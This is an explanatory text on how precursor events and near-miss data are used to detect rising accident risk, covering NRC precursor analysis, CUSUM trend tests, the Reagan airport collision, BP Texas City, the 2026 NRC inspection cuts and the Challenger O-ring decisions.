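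In a much simplified, invented case, a reactor loses its outside electricity supply. It has two diesel generators, each with a 5% chance of failing, and a last-resort pump with a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 25 in a million. If one generator was already broken when the power went out, the chance is 0.05 × 0.01, or 500 in a million. The two events look the same from outside, since in both the lights go out and a generator starts, but the second was twenty times more likely to end with all three out of action.

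Sometimes staff discover that a piece of equipment has been broken for a while, although nothing else has gone wrong. Analysts then work out how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage and multiply that increase by the fraction of a year it lasted. A fault that raises the chance from 1 in 100,000 a year to 3 in 100,000, and lasts three months, adds 5 in a million to the chance of core damage.

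The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* puts the basic cut-off for a precursor at a probability of 1 in a million. A precursor is important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000. Davis-Besse, at about 6 in 1,000, was well above the threshold for a significant precursor. For events such as a sudden shutdown or a power loss, the NRC calculates what the probability would be if the plant permanently lost its normal means of removing heat, and uses that figure as the cut-off if it is higher than 1 in a million.

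For example, on 21 March 2024 a main transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire also damaged the transformer that should then have supplied one set of safety equipment with outside power, so a diesel generator took over. Valves that should have automatically cut the flow of water to the steam generators did not. The excess water cooled the reactor, and its pressure fell far enough to trigger the emergency injection signal. Operators reduced the flow by hand, and the pressure recovered before the emergency pumps injected any water. The fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes.

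NRC analysts estimated the conditional probability of core damage from the Waterford fire at 6 in a million. Waterford's cut-off is 18 in a million, so the fire does not count as a precursor. Four months later, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power, shut down and started its diesel generators. That event does count, although its probability was only 4 in a million. Plant-specific cut-offs keep analysts from spending time on uncomplicated shutdowns, but they can also leave an event out of the official count when a less risky one is included.

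The NRC publishes the results once a year, and its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) appeared in June 2026. In *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) describes how analysts narrowed the 165 event reports that plants filed in 2024 to nine precursors. They dismissed 141 in a first screening and studied the other 24. An inspection finding added a tenth precursor. The programme counts precursors regardless of blame, so it included a 2023 generator failure at the Sequoyah plant even though the NRC decided that the company's performance had not been deficient.

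There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two carried nearly 70 times the risk of one of the other 72, so a manager who watched only the yearly count would miss how much of the risk came from just two events.

Hunter found no significant trend in the rate of precursors over the decade, with a p-value of 0.6. If the true rate had been constant, chance would have produced a slope at least that steep about 60% of the time. Among the nine groupings Hunter tested, only precursors at boiling-water reactors had a significant trend, which was downward with a p-value of exactly 0.05. One such result among nine tests is weak evidence. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in three years, tying the record set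 in 1990–92, but that rise was not statistically significant over the ten years.

With about seven precursors a year, a standard trend test would miss a doubling of the rate over the decade roughly half the time. So although the companies' risk management and the NRC's oversight may be working, as Hunter infers from the lack of rising trends, the test is too weak to show it.

### Telling a trend from a run of bad luck

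Companies watching for major accidents usually have only small counts to work with, so it matters how they test them. Suppose a plant has long averaged 2 near misses a quarter. If near misses occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly k in a quarter is e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k! (the Poisson formula). The chance of 5 or fewer is then 98.3%, so 6 or more occur by chance in 1.7% of quarters. A manager might reasonably decide to investigate whenever a quarter has 6 or more.

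Now suppose the next five quarters bring 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 near misses. The manager does nothing because no quarter reaches 6. But the plant has had 21 near misses when 10 would be normal. Chance alone would produce 21 or more in a fixed period of five quarters only about once in 600 times.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detects this kind of slow rise. Each quarter, the manager adds the new count to a running total and subtracts 3. If the total is negative, the manager resets it to zero. A total above 5 triggers an alarm.

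| Quarter | Near misses | After subtracting 3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | +2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

The number 3 is halfway between the normal rate of 2 and the rate of 4 that the manager wants to catch. The total therefore tends to drift down to zero at the normal rate and tends to climb at the higher rate. Resetting at zero stops a long quiet spell from building up a negative total that would later hide a decline in safety.

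Any rule of this kind trades false alarms against delay. The next table compares four rules, assuming that the total starts at zero.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time to a false alarm if the rate stays at 2 | Average delay if the rate jumps to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more in one quarter | 15 years | 4.7 quarters |
| 7 or more in one quarter | 55 years | 9.0 quarters |
| Cumulative sum above 3 | 21 years | 4.2 quarters |
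| Cumulative sum above 5 | About 100 years | 6.2 quarters |

With the alarm set above 5, the cumulative sum takes longer on average to catch a sudden doubling than the simple rule of 6 in a quarter, but it gives just over a seventh as many false alarms. With the alarm set above 3, it catches the doubling sooner on average than the simple rule and still gives fewer false alarms. On the plant's actual figures, it would have gone off in the fourth quarter. A doubling of the danger still takes about a year to notice, and no choice of threshold can make up for the shortage of data. Tracking precursors helps because they happen more often than accidents.

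False alarms also add up across indicators. If a plant watches 50 independent measures, each with a 1.7% chance of a false alarm per quarter, it will have at least one false alarm in more than half of all quarters. Near misses with a common cause come in clusters, which adds to the false alarms. If every alarm means a shutdown, managers will soon raise the thresholds or ignore the alarms. It seems better to keep the thresholds low and make the first response small, such as sending an engineer to look.

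Analysts should also divide a count by exposure, the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. If an airport's near misses rise from 8 to 12 while its flights rise from 40,000 to 60,000, the rate is still 2 per 10,000 flights. If near misses instead fall from 8 to 6 while flights halve to 20,000, the rate rises by 50%, to 3 per 10,000, even though the count has improved. In a cumulative sum, the amount subtracted should also rise and fall with exposure.

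The right measure of exposure is not always available. The API divides the number of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events by total hours worked and multiplies by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 people work in a year. It chose hours partly because every company already records them, but employing more people does not make a refinery's pipes safer. Four events in 4 million hours give a rate of 0.2. If the company automates and cuts the hours to 3 million, the same four events give a rate of 0.27.

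### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, 278 feet above sea level. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a published path that follows the river and passes under the approach to the airport's runway 33.

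The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, had plenty of precursor data. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal accident investigator, published the figures below in urgent recommendations six weeks after the accident. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners made 944,179 landings and take-offs at the airport. On 15,214 occasions an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

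That is about 13 encounters a day by the looser definition and one every two weeks by the stricter one. The closest encounters amount to about one per 11,000 landings and take-offs, but most of those flights never came near a helicopter, so the rate understates the danger to the ones that did. A better denominator would be the number of times an airliner approached runway 33 while a helicopter was on Route 4.

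A cumulative sum might not have helped here, because the warning was the level of close encounters, not a rise in them. If its baseline came from the airport's own past, a steady two a month would have looked normal, and it would have gone off only when encounters became more frequent. Judging a level requires an estimate of how often such an encounter ends in a collision, much like the estimates the NRC makes for its precursors. If the answer were one in a thousand, 26 of the closest encounters a year would mean a collision between an airliner and a helicopter at this airport about once every 38 years. The true figure is unknown, but even a rough estimate would have given the FAA something to compare with the safety it expects of airline travel.

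The FAA did not do enough analysis of this sort, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The FAA also did not act when air traffic controllers at the airport and helicopter operators raised concerns about known conflict areas and recommended changes. JustHelicopters' *NTSB releases final report on Potomac Midair Collision* adds that the FAA had not carried out the regular route reviews its own rules required.

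The Army knew less than the FAA. It had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not know that crews routinely flew above the route's altitude limits. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* notes that the Black Hawk was above its published altitude that night. Some helicopter operators also wrongly believed that staying below the limit kept them clear of airliners, and the airline pilots' charts did not show the helicopter routes.

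The remaining protection was mostly visual separation, in which a pilot who says he can see the other aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes why the other protections did not prevent the collision. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, up to 12 aircraft at a time, although the tower had enough staff to split the job. He told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone on board the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The jet's collision warning system worked as designed, but at that height it gives no instructions on which way to fly.

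Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, also explains why so many close encounters had not worried people more. Visual separation had worked so often that controllers expected it to work and found it harder to notice when it was failing. An analyst could read the 85 closest encounters as successes for visual separation or as occasions when little else kept two aircraft apart. The analyst can't tell which reading is right from the statistics alone, and has to ask what would have happened if the pilot had been looking at the wrong aircraft.

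In January 2026, the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations on the DCA midair collision, with 33 of the recommendations for the FAA and eight for the Army. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) quotes the board's statement of probable cause, which begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach. The board found that a newer collision warning system could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact.

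### When people game the numbers

A manager whose bonus depends on an indicator can improve it by making the plant safer or by changing what gets counted. There is evidence of the second at BP's Texas City refinery. An internal BP team that examined a 2004 fire there concluded that the site's incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes. The refinery's 2005 business plan listed as one of its main safety risks that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. Staff also ticked off start-up steps they had not carried out, and ticked off a safety check on where to put the trailers without any real analysis of the hazard.

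Under-reporting is especially harmful to precursor counts because it can make a rise look like a fall. If real near misses go from 20 to 30 a year while the share that people report drops from 80% to 50%, the official count goes from 16 to 15. A manager who sees fewer reported near misses should find out whether people are reporting a smaller share of them before treating the fall as an improvement.

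Taking safety measures out of the bonus scheme also has drawbacks. Until 2003 the bonus formula at Texas City included the share of process safety actions that staff completed on time. BP then dropped this measure, and the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager in charge of process safety blamed the change. Some of the earlier 95% may have been box-ticking, but some was presumably real work that people stopped doing once it no longer paid.

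Some measures are harder to game than others. The computer history at Texas City recorded the tower levels whether or not an operator reported them, and radar records an aircraft's position regardless of what the pilot thinks. Precise definitions also help. The API excludes the hours of major construction projects from its event rate, since thousands of temporary builders would otherwise make a refinery look safer. HSG254's pairs give some protection too, because a supervisor who signs off inspections that nobody did will find it harder to hide the equipment that then breaks. That check works only for equipment that fails fairly often, so for rare failures someone independent still has to check a sample of the inspected parts.

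### Whether precursors are obvious only in hindsight

Investigators work backwards from an accident, so they find the precursors that led to it but seldom hear of similar events elsewhere that led to nothing. None of the 74 precursors at American reactors between 2015 and 2024 ended in core damage. If one had, that plant's event reports would now look like a series of ignored warnings, while the other plants' reports would look much as they do today.

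The objection is serious, and the best protection against it is to score events by a fixed rule before anyone knows how they will turn out. The NRC's programme does this, but its probabilities come from models, and core damage is far too rare to check them against. The programme can also score only what plants report or inspectors discover. It could not score the cavity at Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the lid, because there was no event report about it.

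Comparing a site with similar ones is another safeguard, since a sign that is common everywhere cannot explain why one place is more dangerous. Texas City compared badly with BP's other refineries. In August 2004 its process safety manager told the site's managers that it accounted for more than 90% of the money that all BP's refineries had lost through process safety incidents that year, and for 45% over five years. A single year's losses can be a fluke, so the five-year share is the more reliable guide. The manager also pointed out that process safety was easy to ignore because accidents were so infrequent.

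## Corrective action programmes and the inspectors who check them

Counting near misses helps only if somebody has to act on the count. American nuclear plants do this mainly through the corrective action programme, the reporting system that some Davis-Besse engineers had stopped using. Its legal basis is Criterion XVI, one of 18 quality assurance rules in Appendix B to the NRC's regulation 10 CFR 50. The criterion requires a licensee to promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", such as failures, defects and departures from requirements. If a condition is significant, the licensee must also find the cause, prevent a repeat and inform the appropriate managers. The criterion sets no deadline and does not define "significant", so companies write their own scales of significance, and a problem's place on the scale largely determines how much work follows.

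### From an oil leak to a trend code

Suppose an operator on her rounds finds a cupful of oil under an emergency feedwater pump, which would supply water to the steam generators if the normal pumps stopped. She files a report saying what she saw, where and when. Anyone on the site can file one, and a plant receives thousands a year. The shift manager first has to decide whether the pump would still work in an emergency. He concludes that it would, because the leak is slow and the oil reservoir is nearly full. If he had decided it wouldn't, the plant would typically have had 72 hours to repair the pump or begin shutting down.

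The next morning a group of managers ranks the new reports by significance. The most serious get a root cause analysis, which can occupy a team for weeks. For those in the middle, one engineer looks for the likely cause. For the rest, staff just fix the problem. The managers put the oil leak in the middle group.

The engineer finds a worn seal on the pump's shaft. The storeroom had supplied a seal made of the wrong rubber for this oil because of a wrong number in the parts catalogue. He checks other equipment for the same fault and finds a second pump with a seal from the same batch. He proposes three actions, each with an owner and a due date: replacing the first pump's seal within two weeks, replacing the second's within a month, and correcting the catalogue within three months.

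As the owners finish their actions, they record what they did and a supervisor closes each one. Six months later, someone who had no part in the work checks that both pumps are dry and the catalogue is correct. Many companies do this effectiveness check only for their more serious problems.

An analyst also codes the report by system, type of fault and cause, so that the company can count similar reports. If "wrong part supplied" is recorded for a fan, a valve and a circuit breaker in the same year, the problem is probably in the storeroom. The engineers responsible for each piece of equipment would have seen only one wrong part.

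### Closing a report without fixing the problem

The company could close the oil leak report at almost any stage without fixing the cause. The managers might rank it too low, so that a mechanic fits another seal from the same batch and nobody asks why the first one failed. The engineer might stop investigating at "worn seal". A supervisor might close the action on the second pump as soon as a work order exists, and maintenance planners with other priorities might then postpone it. Storeroom staff might answer the catalogue action with an email reminding everyone to take care. In every case, the company's database would list the action as complete.

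At Davis-Besse in April 2000, the written answer to the report on boric acid was wrong. The share of reports that a company closes on time is therefore a poor measure of how many problems it has fixed. If a plant closes 6,000 reports a year, and one in twenty is closed without fixing the cause, 300 problems a year remain in the plant but are no longer on the list of open work.

### How the NRC grades reactors

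The NRC monitors American plants through its Reactor Oversight Process, which it started in April 2000, the month of the failed cleaning at Davis-Besse. The agency stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant and sends specialists from its regional offices. It grades each plant on performance indicators, which the companies calculate, and on what inspectors find.

One indicator is the rate of unplanned scrams, which are sudden reactor shutdowns. The company multiplies the number of scrams in the last four quarters by 7,000 (the number of hours in about 80% of a year) and divides by the hours the reactor ran. A result of up to 3 is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours scores 2.6 (green) with three scrams and 3.5 (white) with four.

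Another indicator counts unplanned power changes of more than 20%, and even this simple count can be disputed. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) describes an event at the Hatch plant in Georgia in which power fell by just under 20%. Operators then held it between about 78% and 82% while the level of xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, changed in the core. The industry argues that this later drift in power should not count.

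An inspection finding starts with what the NRC calls a performance deficiency, a failure to meet a requirement or standard that the company could reasonably have foreseen and corrected. If inspectors decide the deficiency is more than minor, it becomes a finding and gets a colour, usually based on how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage. A finding is green if the increase is below 1 in a million, white from 1 in a million, yellow from 1 in 100,000 and red from 1 in 10,000. A three-month fault that adds 5 in a million is therefore white. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that the colours are confusing, because a green indicator means expected performance while a green finding means the company broke a rule.

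The NRC combines indicators and findings in a table called the Action Matrix, which has five columns. Plants in Column 1 get only the baseline inspections. One white result moves a plant to Column 2, where inspectors check whether the company has understood and fixed the cause. Plants in Columns 3 and 4 get broader inspections, and a plant in Column 5 is not allowed to run. For 2025, five reactors were in Column 2 and the rest were in Column 1, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The Bulletin has suggested that the NRC may rate plants too generously.

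In January 2026 the NRC's commissioners made two changes to the matrix. A white finding no longer counts if the company identified the problem itself, though inspectors still follow it up, according to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026). This gives companies a reason to look for problems. The other change is that several white results together no longer put a plant in Column 3. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* explains that this matches the response more closely to the significance of each finding. But several modest problems at one plant may have a common cause, and the old rule gave the NRC an automatic reason to look for it.

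### Inspecting the corrective action programme

The NRC's resident inspectors have long checked corrective action programmes by reading new problem reports, looking for trends twice a year and following a few selected problems in depth. Every two years, a team that included outsiders also examined the whole programme.

In February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed dropping the team visit from the baseline programme and keeping it for plants that gave cause for concern. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), the staff's paper to the commissioners, cites as evidence that checks on corrective action produced 972 findings over ten years, more than any other inspection procedure. Twelve of these findings were white, and none of those came from the team visits.

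Commissioner Bradley Crowell called this reasoning "problematic". *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues that the team's purpose is to judge whether the company's own system works, so that problems get fixed before they lead to white findings. Counting white findings does not measure that. *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* adds that resident inspectors cannot supply the fresh view that outsiders bring. Events at Davis-Besse partly support this, since the senior resident inspector there trusted a programme that he had reviewed himself. But outsiders help only if they choose the right reports to review, and the NRC team that visited in 2001 did not choose the boric acid report.

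Inspectors who check only a few closed reports have a fairly small chance of picking one that hides an unfixed problem. According to *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Rebaselining Public Meeting* (Benney, 2025), the staff wanted to make up for the lost team visit by raising the number of in-depth follow-ups from four a year to seven, and the hours for them from 64 to 90. This would have cut the time for each problem from 16 hours to about 13. If one closed report in twenty hides an unfixed problem, four random picks have a 19% chance of including at least one such report (1 − 0.95⁴), and seven have a 30% chance. Inspectors do not pick at random, and a good one will do better.

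The commissioners kept the team visit but made it smaller. It now takes place every three years instead of every two, covers only the corrective action programme, and has two fewer inspectors (down from four to two, according to Morgan Lewis). If each visit lasts as long as before, inspector time per year falls to a third of its previous level.

### The vote of 25 March 2026

The decision on the team visit was part of the largest revision of the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and an executive order from President Trump in May 2025 had required it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The staff's plan cut baseline inspection by 38%. King's figures are hours per site per year.

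| Area | Before | Staff's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Corrective action, checks on indicators, follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Some of the reduction dates from July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to examine the minimum number of items in each area instead of the usual number. The rest comes from merged procedures, less frequent visits and smaller teams. The staff also recommended spending fewer hours on reviews of boric acid corrosion, citing the industry's performance and a survey.

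The commissioners approved most of the plan on 25 March but went further than the staff in cutting engineering inspections. These inspections, which look for hidden faults in design and maintenance, had taken an average of 280 hours a year. The staff proposed 175 hours a year, but the commissioners chose 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year, a 79% cut (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Chairman Ho Nieh thought that inspectors could sample engineering work through other procedures.

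This weakens one of the staff's arguments. NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* gives four reasons why the agency could still notice a declining safety culture after the combined cuts. The first is that engineering inspectors would still visit every year.

Resident inspectors are to take over some of the specialists' work. Commissioner Matthew Marzano worried that this would overload them and asked for a study of the training they would need. Seven resident offices were already less than 90% staffed in 2025, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026). The NRC also rated itself red on completing its baseline inspections, which it blamed on the government shutdown.

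In a companion decision, the NRC chose to stop staging its own mock attacks on plants after the current three-year cycle and instead watch exercises that the companies run. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) links the change to political interference with the agency.

### What now counts as minor

The commissioners also changed the test for whether a deficiency is minor. Inspectors used to ask, among other things, whether someone could reasonably view the problem as a precursor to a significant event, or whether it might lead to a more significant safety concern. Now a deficiency generally counts as more than minor only if it actually affected safety, for example by causing an unplanned shutdown or leaving a safety system unable to do its job. The new rules took effect on 18 May 2026, and most of the revised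 inspection procedures on 1 July.

Suppose an NRC inspector, not the operator, had discovered the wrong seal in the oil leak example. Under the old questions, the inspector could have argued that a storeroom issuing wrong parts might one day disable a pump, and written a green finding. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) sets out the new rule for safety systems. The deficiency is minor if the pump would have kept working without repair or special measures, and the finding is green if the pump needed them to stay in service.

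The company must still correct a minor deficiency, but the NRC does not publish it as a finding. The staff planned two exceptions. If headquarters agrees, inspectors can write up a problem that is new, keeps coming back or has used up a large part of a safety margin. They can also list noteworthy corrective action reports at the back of the inspection report, so that the next inspector knows what to check.

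### The NRC's case for fewer inspections

The NRC mainly argues that reactors have improved for 25 years while inspection hours have hardly changed. The yearly number of accident precursors has fallen by about 60% since 2000, according to King. Since 2020, scrams have occurred at about half the rate of the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than in 2000–2014, and the number of indicators worse than green has been 86% lower. Thirteen reactors closed over the period and four started or restarted, but the trends per reactor are much the same.

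The improvement looks real, although part of the fall in findings came from changes in how security problems were scored. It is less clear that the improvement justifies fewer inspections. Crowell points out that baseline hours rose to nearly 2,400 per site between 2007 and 2012 before coming down again, so the new total is about half the peak. Precursors showed no significant trend between 2015 and 2024, which suggests that much of the 60% fall came earlier, in years that included the heaviest inspection. Industry-wide totals cannot show whether better plants needed less inspection all along or inspection helped make them better.

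The case for changing the screening is stronger. The number of green findings used to depend partly on who was inspecting. It differed between the NRC's regions, most of all in 2013. After the agency retrained its inspectors in 2015, the number fell and the regions moved closer together. A company could also get the same green finding for a harmless arithmetical error as for a broken pump. Any trend in those counts would therefore have reflected how the inspectors worked as well as how the plants performed.

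### The critics' case for keeping minor findings

Critics reply that minor findings reveal trends. *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026) explains that engineering inspections yield mostly green findings because inspectors are looking for equipment that is close to failing. If a finding requires an actual effect, much of this evidence drops out of the public record. Marzano and Crowell both approved the new screening but objected to making so many changes at once, which Marzano thought might turn a proactive system into a reactive one.

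Some NRC staff objected more strongly, and the official who reviewed the plan for the Midwest region, which includes Davis-Besse, refused to concur. Crowell describes a dissenting view among the staff that the new screening and the loss of the team visit would together let problems go unrecorded until they caused something worse. The commissioners then kept a reduced team visit, which partly meets that objection. Even King's paper lists among the drawbacks that inspectors may miss some hidden faults and take longer to notice the precursors of declining performance.

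Others worry about relying on companies to check themselves. An NRC employee quoted in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) said that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Fukushima, where the operator's self-inspections had overlooked safety problems.

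Davis-Besse only partly supports the critics. Recording the small signs there was not enough, but those records let investigators reconstruct the trend in 2002. Under the new rules, more of the evidence will be only in the company's own files, and inspectors will have to search there for any pattern. The NRC could have fixed the inconsistency without losing the data by defining minor findings more precisely and continuing to count them separately.

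### What data would show who is right

The number of green findings cannot settle the matter. It will fall because the definition changed, whatever happens at the plants.

Precursors are a better measure, but there are too few of them. The NRC plans to finish its main review of the changes by December 2028, two and a half years after the new inspections began. At the average rate of the last decade, American reactors would have about 18 precursors in that time. If the true rate rose by half, a test that gives a false alarm less than 5% of the time would miss the rise about four times in ten. Finding no rise in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence that the cuts were safe.

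The NRC calls a finding self-revealed when nobody noticed the problem until equipment failed or the plant's operation suffered. These findings are more common than precursors, and their number has fallen by between a quarter and a half over twenty years. Most should still count under the new screening, because something actually happened. Their number should stay level or keep falling if the NRC is right. It should rise if the critics are right, and more of the failures should trace back to a problem that someone had already reported and closed.

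The visiting teams could collect more direct evidence. Crowell wants the NRC to use their visits to see how companies treat problems now classed as minor. A team could take a random sample of these problems, classify each one using the old questions without knowing what happened next, and then check how many led to a failure within two years. If the problems that would have been rated green led to failures no more often than the rest, the old threshold was wasting inspectors' time.

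The reviewers will also need the indicators, but in April 2026 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, asked the NRC to drop two of them. One tracks how reliable and available the main safety systems are, which is among the first things that might get worse if hidden faults were accumulating. Crowell also asked the staff to set out by the end of 2026 which results would count as a sign of harm. The commissioners' joint instructions left that request out. They told the staff to readjust the programme if safety declines significantly, but without a threshold fixed in advance, people can argue for years about whether a decline is significant.

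The NRC already holds 25 years of records that analysts could use to test whether minor findings help to prevent serious ones. Around 2013, some NRC regions were issuing many more green (minor) findings than others. If these findings help, plants in the stricter regions should have had fewer white findings, scrams and precursors in the following years, after allowing for differences in age and design. Analysts could also use the records to check whether a plant's own green findings rose before its serious problems did.

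## How rising danger signs come to be treated as normal

On 23 January 1986, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama marked damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets as closed in its problem-tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Five days later, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had asked for the closure in December. When the Presidential Commission investigating the accident asked one of the company's engineers why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's managers said the entry was a mistake.

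By then NASA and Thiokol had spent more than four years deciding, flight after flight, that the damage was acceptable. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from the expected standard because earlier departures did no harm. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she stressed that a departure plain to outsiders seems normal to people inside the organisation.

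The process starts when equipment does something its designers did not expect and engineers find an explanation that makes the anomaly look limited. Managers accept the anomaly up to a certain limit, and the equipment goes back into use. When a worse anomaly appears, managers compare it with the last limit they accepted instead of the original design, and they raise the limit a little. If they accept a tenth more damage each time, after eight increases they are accepting more than twice as much as at first (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), without anyone having approved a doubling.

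### The seals that were not supposed to burn

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments that crews assembled at the launch site. The segments met at three "field joints" in each booster, and another joint connected the nozzle. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint, with putty in front of them to keep the heat away. The designers expected no hot gas to reach the rings.

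Engineers had doubts about the joint's design before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 test, they filled a booster casing with pressurised water, and the joint opened where Thiokol had calculated it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch chief then sent two memos, the first warning of "catastrophic failure", and investigators found no reply to either. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, so the joint officially had no backup. NASA's rules required a backup, but headquarters waived the rule a week before the next launch.

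This is how NASA and Thiokol responded to the main signs of damage, according to the Presidential Commission.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a field-joint ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty; the top-level review of the next flight did not discuss it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
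| January 1985, joints at 53°F | Soot got past the first ring in two field joints and heat reached a second ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the second ring lost 0.032 | Managers blamed an inadequate leak test, imposed a formal constraint on launches and waived it for each of the next six |
| October 1985 | Soot got past the first ring in two field joints | The top-level review of the next flight did not discuss it |

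The limit of 0.090 inches came after the first erosion and was only about 5% below the damage a ring had survived in the test. In April 1985 a ring lost nearly twice the limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, explained that the calculation assumed a ring that had sealed, and this one hadn't. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, pointed out that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too. Mulloy replied that a stronger leak test would catch any ring that couldn't seal.

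That leak test shows how a sensible precaution can make a problem worse. Technicians pumped air between the two rings to check the seal. At low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages, but the stronger air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later shot through them. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Both organisations knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

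Vaughan's *System Effects* gives three reasons why engineers did not read the damage as a growing danger. First, some signals were mixed. After November 1981, the field joints came back clean on every flight whose boosters NASA recovered until February 1984, so the engineers thought they understood the problem. Second, some signals were weak because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol described the cold before the January 1985 launch as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Third, signals became routine. Eight of the nine flights in 1985 returned with damage or heating in a nozzle joint, which happened so regularly that it began to look like normal operation.

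### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that forecasters expected about 26°F at the Florida launch site the next morning. The rubber rings in the booster's joints had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition, but cold stiffens rubber, which makes a ring slower to follow the metal when a joint opens. In Thiokol's laboratory tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the metal moved away. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

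At 8.45 that evening the engineers made their case by telephone to managers at Marshall and at the launch site. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching unless the rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported him. According to testimony in the Presidential Commission report, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. His objection had some force against a permanent rule, but in a first call that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

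Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, but the Thiokol group took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay, using photographs of the soot and a sketch of the joint. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then agreed to recommend the launch. When Kilminster read out the new position, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

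This is a clear case of an overridden recommendation, meaning one that the responsible manager rejects, defers, weakens or leaves undone. The people with the final say on the launch never heard about the recommendation. Marshall's managers considered the matter settled at their own level, partly because no launch rule mentioned joint temperature and so nobody needed a waiver. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched had he known.

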